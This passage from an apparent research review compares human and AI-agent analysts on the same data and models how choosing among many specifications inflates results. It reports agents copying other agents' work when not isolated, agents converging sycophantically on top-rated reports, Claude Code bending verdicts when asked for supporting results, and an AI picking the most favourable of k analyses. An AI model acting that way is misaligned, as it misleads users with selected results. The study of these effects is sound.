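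They define an AI "error" as a systematic difference from the human results. O'Donovan (2026), who discussed the paper at a conference, describes the human distribution as its benchmark for accepted practice. A difference from that benchmark need not be a mistake, and Menkveld (2026) acknowledges that treating human results as the gold standard is debatable.

| Yearly change in | Median, humans | Median, GPT-5.2 | Interquartile range, humans | Interquartile range, GPT-5.2 |
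|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Realised spread | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Realised spread, client orders | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Client orders at the market price | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the AI's estimates are less dispersed than the human teams'. The middle half of its reported estimates spans a narrower range than theirs on three of the six hypotheses, an equal range on one and a wider range on two. The claim holds better for the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which was smaller for GPT-5.2 on five hypotheses.

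Huang and colleagues' main evidence comes from a multiverse that Menkveld and colleagues had built from the teams' most important choices. For market efficiency, it has seven forks and 1,440 specifications. Huang and colleagues matched every team and every run to its nearest specification and compared the resulting estimates. GPT-5.2's estimates varied less than the teams' on all six hypotheses, and on two of them its interquartile range was zero.

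The matching leaves out some of the variation, though. For the share of client orders placed at the market price, the matched estimates of all 158 runs lie between −1.1% and −0.1% a year, but a tenth of the estimates the runs reported were about 120% a year or higher. Runs that made the same choices on the list must have differed in parts of the code the list does not cover, and some of those differences may be mistakes.

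On the choices that the list does cover, the runs were strikingly uniform. The table shows the percentages for market efficiency.

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a straight-line trend | 36 | 100 |
| Averages relative changes | 58 | 0 |
| Samples the data daily | 32 | 1 |
| Samples the data yearly | 45 | 75 |
| Leaves outliers untreated | 66 | 100 |
| Keeps the first and last half hour of trading | 76 | 100 |

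The agents' uniformity shifted the estimates as well as narrowing their spread. In the matched estimates for market efficiency, the median was −4.8% a year for the human teams and +3.5% for GPT-5.2. The choice of model contributed most to this gap. The researchers call the result "precision without alignment". Weak human teams do not seem to explain the gap, because the eight teams in the top quarter for credentials, reproducibility and peer ratings had medians close to those of all 164, though eight is a small sample.

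Part of the difference reflects well on the AI, because no run averaged relative changes, the method that produced the most absurd human trends. Huang and colleagues call this difference a "benevolent" error but take no position on whether the humans or the AI are right in general.

GPT-5.2's training data may also have included text about the human study, which had been public since 2021. The researchers gave the model the first halves of several paragraphs from the paper and asked it to complete them, and it did not reproduce the originals. They acknowledge that the paper could still have been in the training data, but argue that knowledge of the study would probably have made the runs resemble the human teams more. Three earlier OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, made similar choices.

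### 150 Claude agents and one fund

In March 2026, Gao and Xiao reported on 150 runs of Claude Code in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could look at the data, which had more than 7 billion rows and covered every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the American S&P 500 share index.

The instructions asked whether each of six features of the market had changed over time and gave no hint about the direction of any change. Each agent worked in an isolated container, explored the data, wrote and corrected its own code, and delivered a report. The isolation was necessary because, in trial runs without it, some agents found other agents' work on the same computer and copied it.

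Gao and Xiao converted every estimate to a percentage change per year. Their revised paper, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, also reports the share of the variance in the estimates explained by the most influential single choice.

| Feature | Median estimate (% a year) | Interquartile range (points) | Most influential choice | Variance explained | Interquartile range within one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
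| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | absolute or signed values | 17% | 1.45–2.73 |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | logarithm or raw level | 88% | 0.003–0.11 |
| Realised spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 14% | 1.26–3.26 |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11–0.25 |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | logarithm or raw level | 21% | 0.005–0.12 |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | which measure | 62% | 1.35–2.59 |

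The interquartile ranges ran from 0.6 to 15 times the median agent's standard error and exceeded three times on four of the six features.

The clearest case is the question "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell by nearly 5% a year. Both findings are correct, because the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls if the share price goes up. Agents that chose the same measure agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point, so almost all of the spread came from the choice between two reasonable measures, which the question left open.

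The instructions defined the quoted spread as the gap between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell and the highest price at which anyone offers to buy. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, and they disagreed slightly only because they fitted the trend differently. Fitting the logarithm of the spread estimates a constant percentage change, while fitting the raw level estimates a constant change in dollars, which Gao and Xiao then converted to a percentage.

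A single choice explains most of the variance for only three of the six features. For volatility it explains 21%, yet the estimates of agents that made the same choice are much closer together than those of agents in general. A few extreme estimates probably account for much of the remaining variance, as they may have in the immigration study. For price impact, the range in the table leaves out one option, which only six agents chose and which had an interquartile range of 6.98 points.

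Market efficiency was the most complicated question. A market is efficient in this sense if past price changes do not help predict the next one. An agent can test this with the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each price change follows the one before and should be zero in an efficient market. A move from −0.10 to −0.05 is a rise in the signed value but a fall in the absolute value. The median trend was +1.6% a year among agents that used the absolute value and −0.6% among those that kept the sign.

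### House styles

Gao and Xiao found that the two Claude models had different habits, or "empirical styles". To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio, which compares price movements over long and short periods. If price changes are unpredictable, the variance over a month of 21 trading days should be about 21 times the variance over one day. Opus also tended to use logarithms where Sonnet used raw levels. The two models differed significantly on all six features, so a person who switches between them changes the analysis without meaning to.

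They repeated the independent stage with 35 runs of OpenAI's Codex, using two models, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. The Codex and Claude agents produced similar median estimates where the question left little doubt about what to measure. The median trend in the quoted spread was −6.2% a year for both, and in volatility it was +2.9% for Codex and +3.1% for Claude. For trading volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured the number of shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The interquartile range of the volume estimates was 1.7 points for Codex and 10.7 for Claude.

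All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, as all 158 GPT-5.2 runs had done on the European data. Gao and Xiao think they may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year in their instructions. That can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5.2 had the same instructions as the human teams, and only about a third of those teams fitted such a trend. Seeing the data made no difference to this choice, since the Claude agents could look at it and GPT-5.2 could not.

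Much of the variation also arises between identical runs of one model. A language model picks each piece of its output at random from likely continuations, so the same prompt can lead to a different measure or statistical model each time. The 158 GPT-5.2 runs used the same prompt and the same version of the model, and still produced the spread in the table above. According to *When AI Analysts Disagree*, similar studies by other groups with different data and models, including Cui and Alexander (2026), reached the same broad conclusion.

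### Review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then gave the agents two rounds of feedback modelled on the human study. In the first round, one Sonnet and one Opus reviewer scored each report and wrote comments, and the agent revised its work. The spread of estimates stayed almost the same on every feature. In response to the feedback, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the agents moved in no particular direction. Over all six features, 28% moved towards the median estimate and 36% away from it.

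The agents then saw the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, the interquartile range of their estimates fell by 80 to 99%. Of the 87 agents that had measured market efficiency with the autocorrelation, 62 switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used. For price impact, 99% of the agents ended up using the same measure.

The results for trading volume suggest that the agents weren't responding to good arguments in the top reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for either measure, the agents should have moved mostly one way. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents agreed on whom to copy, not on what was correct. They suspect this happened because language models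 tend to go along with whatever a user presents to them.

The human teams may also have converged partly through imitation, since they too read five top papers and could then adopt anyone's result. Human review seemed to help where AI review did not, but this difference is less clear than it looks, because the human study found no clear effect of the written comments alone on the nonstandard error. The AI study used one round of simple review prompts, and Gao and Xiao say a better design might do more.

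Gao and Xiao's experiment with AI agents cost $1,558. Menkveld and colleagues estimated that theirs took about 27 years of human work. Because agents are cheap, Gao and Xiao then used them to examine the choices behind ten published papers. The low cost also makes it tempting to run an agent many times and trust the majority result.

### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

A user who had run only Codex on the trading volume question would presumably have concluded that volume had fallen, because 34 of the 35 runs counted shares. With Claude, 60% of the runs would have shown that volume had grown. The Codex runs nearly all agreed because they favored the same measure, and their agreement did not show whether that measure suited the user's purpose.

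Agreement between agents is evidence for an answer only if they would have agreed less had it been wrong. Suppose there are two ways to analyse some data, A and B, and each is equally likely to be right. If a model always picks A, 20 runs will agree whether or not A is right, so the chance that A is right is still one half. If each run instead had a 70% chance of picking the right method, independently of the others, and all 20 agreed, their choice would almost certainly be right. Real agents lie somewhere between these cases, and a user who sees only the results can't tell where.

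Like the brain-scan teams, the human finance teams were not independent. Menkveld and colleagues calculated that the 164 teams were equivalent to between 21 and 86 independent tests, depending on the hypothesis. Runs of one model that also make the same choices must be equivalent to fewer independent tests. For the clients' share of volume, at least half of the GPT-5.2 runs had the same matched estimate, so adding runs was mostly like running one script again.

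The health service in the phone-call example would face the same problem. If its AI always used patients' survey answers as the outcome, 20 runs could use different exclusions, controls and statistical models, and all would find that calls helped by 5 to 10 points. None would show that the effect is between −1 and 4 points when measured with pharmacy records.

Agreement between different companies' models is better evidence, because it holds despite at least some differences in style. Both companies' agents found the same fall in the quoted spread, a measure the instructions had defined. Agreement with people is better still. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Serafin Grundl, in which AI systems and human economists did the same causal analyses. Their median estimates were generally similar, but the human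 estimates included more extreme values.

Grundl also had AI models review the work, and they all gave the same ranking, with Codex running GPT-5.4 first and the human researchers last. Like the agreement among the AI analysts, this may reflect a shared bias toward certain methods. A human majority can also be wrong. More than half of the finance teams averaged relative changes, which was a serious mistake for those using daily data and one that the AI runs avoided.

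When every run makes the same choice, researchers have to change that choice on purpose to see whether it affects the answer, because more runs would only repeat it. Huang and colleagues recommended something close to this in June 2026, urging researchers to audit the choices that an AI makes without reporting them.

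## Published findings reanalysed, 100 studies by people and ten by AI agents

The organisers of the red-card, brain-scan, immigration and finance studies chose their own data sets, and they may have picked questions that leave analysts unusually free. If so, an ordinary published finding could hold up much better when reanalysed. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) had people reanalyse 100 published studies to test this. Later that year, Gao and Xiao had AI agents do something similar with ten studies.

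### Choosing the studies and the analysts

The 100 studies came from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence agency DARPA to study the reliability of research. SCORE had drawn a stratified random sample of 600 articles from about 30,000 published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing. Aczel and colleagues went through this sample until they had 100 studies with the original data available and a claim that matched exactly one statistical test in the article. All of these tests had given a significant result.

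They also left out any study whose published result SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce. This may have removed many studies, since The New York Times (2026) reported that when the SCORE team had to write its own code, it got exactly the published result less than half the time. The 100 studies are therefore probably more reliable than the literature they came from.

Of 1,141 volunteers, 457 finished at least one reanalysis. They produced 504 in total, about five per study. Volunteers needed experience with statistics, and they chose the studies closest to their expertise. They worked alone and received co-authorship and $100 per reanalysis.

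The analysts could read the original article, so the published method may have influenced theirs. Aczel and colleagues accepted this risk because hiding the method would often have obscured the claim. They note that some analysts may also have wanted to find something new, which would have led them away from the published method.

Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they tested the claim in whatever way they thought best, with as many analyses as they liked, and gave one conclusion. In the second, they produced a single estimate to compare with the one in the article. For this task the organisers sometimes fixed details such as exclusions, but never the statistical model.

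### Agreement on the number and on the conclusion

Aczel and colleagues converted the estimates to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If pupils with a new textbook score 52 on average and other pupils 50, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.2. They preregistered a rule to count two estimates as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other.

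| | Result |
|---|---|
| **The number** | |
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original | 34% of 396 |
| Estimates within 0.20 of the original | 57% of 396 |
| Studies with every estimate within 0.05 | 5 of 95 |
| Studies with every estimate within 0.20 | 22 of 95 |
| **The conclusion** | |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% of 504 |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% of 504 |
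| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% of 504 |
| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 34 of 100 |
| Claims that more than half of reanalysts supported | 80 of 100 |

The figure of 34% appears twice by coincidence. One is a share of estimates and the other a share of claims.

A tolerance of 0.05 is strict. In an experiment with 100 people per group, the standard error of d is about 0.14, so a reanalysis can be off by 0.05 and still be well within ordinary sampling error. The 43% of estimates that were off by more than 0.20 are harder to dismiss, because 0.20 is nearly half the median original effect of 0.43.

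The original conclusions held up better than the numerical estimates, and only 11 of the 504 reanalyses found the opposite effect. Analyses of the immigration data gave significant results in both directions, but that seems unusual. For a typical published claim, the main risk is that another analyst finds no effect. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, opens by stating that the reanalysts' conclusions were "completely different" from the original ones, but later correctly states that most reanalyses confirmed the original studies.

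The disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. If every reanalysis had had the same 74% chance of supporting its claim, all five analysts would have supported about 22 of the 100 claims. In fact all five supported 34, so some claims must have been more likely than others to be supported. For 20 claims, half or fewer of the reanalysts supported what the article said.

The number of unanimous claims also depends on how many analysts test each one. If 90% of all competent analysts would support a claim, five of them will all support it 59% of the time, but 29 of them, as in the red-card study, will do so only 5% of the time. A third is therefore not a fixed measure of how much social science is robust. SCORE also repeated studies with new data, and the success rate of those replications depends on how success is defined. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural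 sciences* (2026), it ranges from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen methods.

The new estimates also tended to be smaller. The average effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. I would expect some drop even without deliberate p-hacking, because a team whose defensible analysis happened to give a large effect is more likely to get a significant result and publish it.

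### Expertise and study design

Self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference to how often analysts matched the original estimate or conclusion. Most analysts rated themselves highly, though, so this is weak evidence about beginners. Other analysts judged the quality of some of the reanalyses, and conclusions were robust somewhat more often among those rated medium quality than among those rated high quality, which may be noise. Large samples were not associated with more robust conclusions either.

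Of the analysts, 8% already knew the study they reanalysed. These analysts reached the original conclusion more often than the rest, but 17% of their reanalyses did not reach it.

The design of the study mattered more. Reanalysts unanimously supported nearly half of the claims from experiments, but less than a third of those from observational data, which researchers collect without controlling who gets which treatment. Aczel and colleagues suggest this is because experiments have fewer variables and so leave analysts fewer choices. They ran no significance tests on any of these comparisons and present them as hypotheses for later work. If they are right, an AI that analyses survey answers or company records has more choices to make than one that analyses a randomised trial.

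### Populations, designs and analyses

A published estimate could also have come out differently because the researchers studied other people or designed the experiment another way. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared these sources of variation with the choice of analysis. They used the heterogeneity factor

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

where σ² is the variance due to sampling and τ² is the extra variance between populations, designs or analysts. H is the number by which one would have to multiply the standard error to allow for the extra variation. If H is 1 there is none, and if H is 2 the standard error should be twice as large.

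| Source of variation | Estimates of H | Papers | Median H | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | 70 | 13 | 1.08 | 1.00–3.91 |
| Designs | 11 | 2 | 3.36 | 1.92–10.44 |
| Analyses | 5 | 3 | 4.08 | 1.72–12.69 |

The estimates for populations come from projects in which many laboratories ran the same psychology experiment. The estimates for designs come from studies that randomly assigned participants to different experiments on the same hypothesis. One of the two papers, *Competition and moral behavior*, used 45 such designs.

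The figure for analyses is the least certain. It rests on five hypotheses, and the largest value, 12.69, is for the red-card study. Two teams with very small standard errors produced most of that, and without them H falls to 2.72. Holzmeister and colleagues could not include the brain-scan, immigration or finance studies. The brain-scan teams, for example, had reported verdicts without effect sizes. The method also assumes that each estimate comes from separate data, but the analysts shared data, so Holzmeister and colleagues think the true H is higher. They also cite critics who say that vague questions inflate it.

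All five hypotheses come from the kind of single-data-set study that may have picked unusually open questions, so the median of 4.08 can't show what is typical. Holzmeister and colleagues are cautious about it too. They say that a conservative reading would roughly double the standard error, but that it is too early to recommend any particular multiplier. Doubling would already matter a great deal. In the phone-call trial, the standard error would rise from 4 to 8 points and the p-value for the 10-point effect from 0.013 to about 0.2. (A trial probably deserves a smaller correction, since Holzmeister and colleagues also expect experiments to leave analysts fewer choices.)

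They also calculated how heterogeneity affects the share of significant results that are true. If 30% of tested hypotheses are true and studies have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, 88.5% of significant results are true with no heterogeneity, and 49.2% are true when H is 2. Here, "true" means true on average across the defensible populations, designs and analyses.

Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson disputed the low figure for populations. They argued that the laboratories had recruited similar people, and calculated values of 1.7 to 9.6 from their own data. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, recalculated these from the parts of the data with enough samples and got 1.0 to 3.2, or at most 1.7 without inattentive participants. They agree that more varied populations could give larger values. The dispute doesn't affect the estimates for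 designs and analyses.

### Listing, rating, running and reviewing

A study with five analysts per claim finds only a few of the possible analyses. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the November 2026 version of their paper, Gao and Xiao tried to cover the defensible ones systematically. Their 150 agents on the stock market data had mostly rediscovered the same choices, so they asked one agent for a full list. Their procedure, agentic multiverse analysis, starts from a published paper's data and code, and an agent must first reproduce the published estimates. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 did the main work, which has four steps.

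1. Listing. One agent lists every option a competent researcher might consider for each decision, including options it suspects are wrong. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
2. Rating. Another agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and gives a reason. A valid option must estimate the quantity that the paper's claim is about, suit the study's design, and not duplicate another option. This agent also selects the four to eight decisions that matter most and fixes the method for calculating p-values. No estimates exist at this point.
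3. Running. A third agent writes a script that runs the selected combinations.
4. Review. A fourth agent checks the script, recomputes a few results and sends back serious errors. Across ten papers it found five errors that made results untrustworthy and 41 other major ones.

Before the run starts, a person checks which published estimate counts as the headline. The agents' work cost $28 to $96 per paper and took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time.

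The agents with opposing beliefs about immigration saw 100 results before choosing one to report. Here the agent that rules out options sees no estimates, and the script reports everything that remains. Of 1,857 options, the rating agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.

### Ten papers and 1,755 estimates

Gao and Xiao applied this to ten papers from one leading management journal, which they call A to J to protect the authors. Seven are on information systems, two on finance and one on economics. The table gives the share of specifications whose estimate has the same sign as the published effect, and the share that also have a p-value below 0.05. Papers D and F each have two results. The last column gives the results when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure.

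| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Published sign and significant | The same with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | – |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% | – |
| F, secondary analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% | not comparable |
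| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% |

The reanalysed results usually have the same direction as the published effect, but they usually aren't significant. Among the ten main results, only Paper E's has the published sign in less than half of the specifications, and only those of Papers D and F are significant in more than half. Gao and Xiao write in their abstract that some conclusions hold across every validated specification, but this is true only of the direction of the effect.

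A high share of significant specifications doesn't make a finding true. In Paper J, 91 specifications are significant in the published direction, but 90 of them also show an "effect" before the treatment. This suggests that the treated and untreated cases already differed.

Another agent compared the results with the text of each paper. In five of the ten papers, the paper's own data did not support an explicit assurance about the analysis. In one, the authors wrote that clustering the standard errors differently doesn't change the results, but every headline estimate loses significance when this is done. The authors' choices fared better where they had named the alternative and argued for their own option.

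### Paper A step by step

Paper A studies a policy that took effect on a single date. The analyst fits one curve to the outcome before that date and another after it, and takes the jump between them as the policy's effect. The grid varied the sample, the definition of the outcome, the length of time included on either side of the date, the shape of the curves, and the weight given to observations close to the date. This produced 216 specifications, of which 191 gave distinct estimates.

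All of the estimates are positive, which strongly supports the direction of the effect. Only 30% of the distinct estimates are significant, and significance depends mostly on how the outcome is defined. With the published definition, 58% are significant, compared with 2% with the alternative, although the authors had said that this choice made little difference.

The rating agent had also ruled out the paper's control variables. Several were measured after the policy began, so the policy could have changed them, and two jumped on the policy date. Without these controls, the median estimate is half the published one.

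Gao and Xiao then tested the whole curve, much as Simonsohn and colleagues did with the hurricane names. They pretended that the policy had started on each of 172 other dates and compared the resulting estimates with the real ones. The real curve was unusual compared with the false ones, with a p-value of 0.035. The script's original version of this test had given 0.09, but many of its false dates were so close to the real one that the policy's true start fell inside their comparison window, so Gao and Xiao moved the false dates farther away.

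This was a sensible correction, and they report both numbers. But they made it after the script had produced results, and it moved the p-value across the threshold. Fixing the method in advance had still left open a choice that determined whether the curve counted as significant.

### How much depends on the ratings

The results depend partly on which model lists and rates the options. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the work, it gave the same rating as the first model to 221 of the 334 options that Gao and Xiao could match (66%). The models agreed more often when rating statistical methods (74%) than when rating choices of what to measure and in whom (60%).

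Gao and Xiao count six of the ten overall verdicts as agreeing, but the shares in the table agree much less. Paper F is left out of this comparison because the repeat covered only its secondary analysis and scored it against the wrong sign. Among the other nine, Papers D, J and A have the highest shares in the original run, and all three have 0% in the repeat. Papers I, H and B have the highest shares in the repeat, but 10%, 0% and 9% in the original. The verdicts on J do agree in substance, because the original run's check for effects before treatment also went against the paper. Otherwise, a high share from one model is not much evidence that another model would find the same. Low shares from both, as for C, E and G, are more informative.

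Most of the disagreement comes from how the models calculated p-values. Paper H's data come from a random assignment, so the original run redrew the assignment many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large effect. No specification was significant under this test. GPT-5.6 Sol used a different resampling method, under which 38% of specifications were significant. For Paper D, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that there were too few treated and untreated units for any p-value to be informative. The models could therefore agree on the direction of an effect but disagree on whether it was significant.

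In Paper I, the results differed because GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never listed an adjustment that the original run made in every specification. It adjusted for a trend that already separated the treated and untreated groups before treatment. Leaving it out of every specification in the agents' grid made the published result look sturdier.

The ratings are more dependable where textbooks give a clear answer. In Paper C, as in the example of schools and pupils, whole areas received the treatment but the standard errors were calculated for smaller units, which the rating agent called invalid. Calculating them by area raises the p-value for the published specification from below 0.001 to 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol also found that the result was not significant. On a similar problem in Paper B, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both gave the same ruling as the original run. On Papers A, D and H, where several methods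 are defensible, GPT-6 Astra was stricter than both the original run and GPT-5.6 Sol, and twice refused to endorse any headline p-value.

Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. This would help with Paper I, but not with Paper H, where the models had the options but differed on which one should count. Outside researchers can't settle these cases because the grids and reports for the ten papers are confidential.

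### How common fragile findings are

Gao and Xiao drew only five of the ten papers at random, from one year of the journal's non-experimental papers. They chose three others while building the system and two for their focus on information systems. They say the results should not be read as an estimate for the whole archive, which has more than 400 packages. Even if all ten had been drawn at random, finding mostly significant specifications in two of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

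People supported the published claim in 74% of their reanalyses, while eight of the ten main results in Gao and Xiao's project were significant in less than half of the specifications. The selection of papers partly explains the gap, since Aczel and colleagues included experiments and Gao and Xiao did not. The people had also read the article and could weigh several analyses before giving a conclusion, whereas Gao and Xiao count a specification only if its p-value is below 0.05, under a method that is often stricter than the original paper's. A low share of significant specifications can also mean that the study was too small to detect its effect reliably.

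The two projects also weight analyses differently. Holzmeister and colleagues describe a many-analysts study as a multiverse in which each specification is weighted by how often analysts choose it. In Gao and Xiao's grid, an unusual combination counts as much as the one most researchers would pick. The human figure is therefore a better guide to whether another researcher would agree with a published claim, while the grid better shows what an analyst could have reported. For eight of the ten papers, the grid contained some specifications that supported the published conclusion and others that did not, so an analyst could have reported either result using an analysis the rating agent had allowed.

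## How much an AI gains by choosing its own analysis

How much an analyst gains from being able to report either result depends on how much the results of defensible analyses vary compared with sampling error, and on how many of those analyses the analyst runs before choosing. The simple model below combines the two as an illustration. No published study has tested it as a whole.

### The best of k analyses

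Suppose that every specification produces

reported estimate = true effect + sampling error + analytic deviation

The sampling error has a standard deviation of σ and is the same for every specification, because they all use the same data. The analytic deviation has a standard deviation of τ and differs between specifications. Both are normally distributed. The analyst reports σ as the standard error because the usual formula uses only one specification.

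If τ equals σ and there is no true effect, an AI that runs one specification, with no preference about the answer, gets an estimate whose standard deviation is √(σ² + τ²), or 1.41σ. The estimate lies more than 1.96σ from zero, and so counts as significant, about 17% of the time instead of 5%, equally often in each direction.

To get a positive answer, an AI can run k specifications and report the highest estimate. The sampling error stays the same, but the analytic deviation is the largest of k draws. If these deviations are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, choosing the highest estimate adds 1.54τ on average with 10 specifications and 2.51τ with 100, whatever the true effect is. In the phone-call trial the standard error was 4 percentage points. If τ is also 4 points, the best of 10 specifications overstates the effect by about 6 points on average and the best of 100 by about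 10, which is the whole effect the AI reported to the health service.

The table gives the chance of a significant result when there is no true effect. The last three columns include only results in the wanted direction.

| Size of τ | One analysis, either direction | One analysis, wanted direction | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 17% | 8% | 36% | 69% |
| 2.1σ | 40% | 20% | 79% | over 99% |
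| 2.8σ | 51% | 25% | 90% | over 99% |

The two larger ratios come from the immigration data, which Miao and colleagues analysed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026. The middle 95% of their agents' estimates covered a range 0.040 wide, while the 95% interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average, so τ was about 2.8 times σ. Dividing each estimate by its own standard error first gives a lower ratio, presumably because specifications with extreme estimates also tend to have large standard errors. The middle 95% of the resulting Z-scores run from −5.3 to 2.9, a range 2.1 times as wide as for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

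The human teams' results provide a rough check on the middle row. About 42% of their immigration estimates were significant in one direction or the other, close to the model's 40% for unselected analyses. This is encouraging, but the teams all used the same data set, so their estimates share a single draw of sampling error, and the true effect may not be zero.

### Where the model oversimplifies

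The model treats each specification's deviation as a random draw. This assumption fits the human immigration study, where recorded choices explained almost none of the variation, a result that Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, consider the most worrying in the many-analysts literature. The assumption fits AI agents less well, since Miao and colleagues could usually predict the sign of an agent's estimate from its choices. An AI that can make the same prediction can choose the measure that tends to give the desired answer, without drawing 100 times.

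Real spreads are also not normal, so the normal model can underestimate or overestimate the gain from choosing. The finance teams produced a few implausibly large estimates, which make the best of k far more extreme than the model predicts. The AI agents' estimates for trading volume fell into two tight clusters, one for dollars and one for shares, so the best of 100 is hardly better than the best of two, provided the two include one from each cluster.

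Specifications from one analyst resemble one another. In the psychology simulation, 72 overlapping analyses produced about as many false positives as 18 independent ones would have. If the same proportion held here, 100 specifications would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones. The largest of 25 independent draws averages 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the 69% in the first row would fall to about 50%.

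The number of defensible specifications is also limited. The phone-call trial has 24, and once the AI has run them all, further searching finds no estimate above 10 points. Even when the number is unlimited, each additional specification adds less. Going from 10 specifications to 100 raises the best estimate by 0.97τ, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another 0.73τ.

The model above covers only estimates, but an answerer can also bend the rule for reaching a verdict. Alizadeh and colleagues saw Claude Code do this when they asked it for supporting results, and its verdicts changed far more than its estimates. The model's percentages can therefore understate what an answerer gains.

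### The spread in each study

The value of τ matters more than any of these refinements. The table lists the spread each study found, and the last column gives τ/σ where the published figures allow the calculation.

| Data | Analysts | Spread of estimates | Significance or verdicts | τ ÷ σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 29 human teams | odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93 | 20 significant, 9 not | 2.5 |
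| Red cards, programming trial, election surveys | agents on four models, early 2026 | negative to positive on the surveys | support 34 to 66 points higher with a strongly support-seeking persona than with a sceptical one | – |
| Brain scans | 70 human teams | similar maps of different strength | divided on 5 of 9 hypotheses | – |
| Immigration | 73 human teams | a quarter significantly negative, 17% significantly positive | 61% of verdicts against, 26% for, 13% untestable | – |
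| Immigration | Claude Sonnet 4.6, July 2026 | 71% of 4,392 estimates below zero | significant in both directions | 2.1–2.8 |
| Immigration | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, June 2026 | close to the human estimates | 2 and 3 of 20 runs in support | – |
| Eucalyptus seedlings | human teams, 85 estimates | average near zero, a few far away | about a third significant, in both directions | – |
| European futures | 164 human teams | interquartile range 0.8 to 21.4 points a year | – | 0.6–2.0 |
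| European futures | GPT-5.2, 158 runs, March 2026 | interquartile range 0.1 to 8.4 points | – | – |
| American share fund | 150 Claude agents, March 2026 | interquartile range 0.4 to 10.7 points | 90 found trading volume growing, 60 shrinking | 0.4–11 |
| 100 published studies | 457 people | 34% of estimates within 0.05 of the original | 74% reached the original conclusion | – |
| Ten management papers | Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, November 2026 | 22 to 100% with the published sign | 0 to 78% also significant | – |

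The red-card figure excludes two teams with tiny standard errors. It would be 12.7 if they were included. The figures for the American fund come from *When AI Analysts Disagree*, with interquartile ranges divided by 1.35 to convert them to standard deviations.

A ratio of 1 is near the middle for the human finance teams, so the first row of the model fairly describes a quantitative field with a loosely worded question. The higher ratios come from questions that the organisers may have picked because they were open. Doubling the standard error, which Holzmeister and colleagues described as a conservative correction for analytic choices, corresponds to a τ of 1.7σ. The ratio is probably well below 1 for a randomised trial with one outcome, though none of these studies measured that case.

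### What a search costs

The other input, k, is the number of models run, which used to depend on the analyst's patience. The human teams in the immigration study averaged about 18 models each. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent in Miao and colleagues' experiment ran 100 in about 15 minutes for about $1.68.

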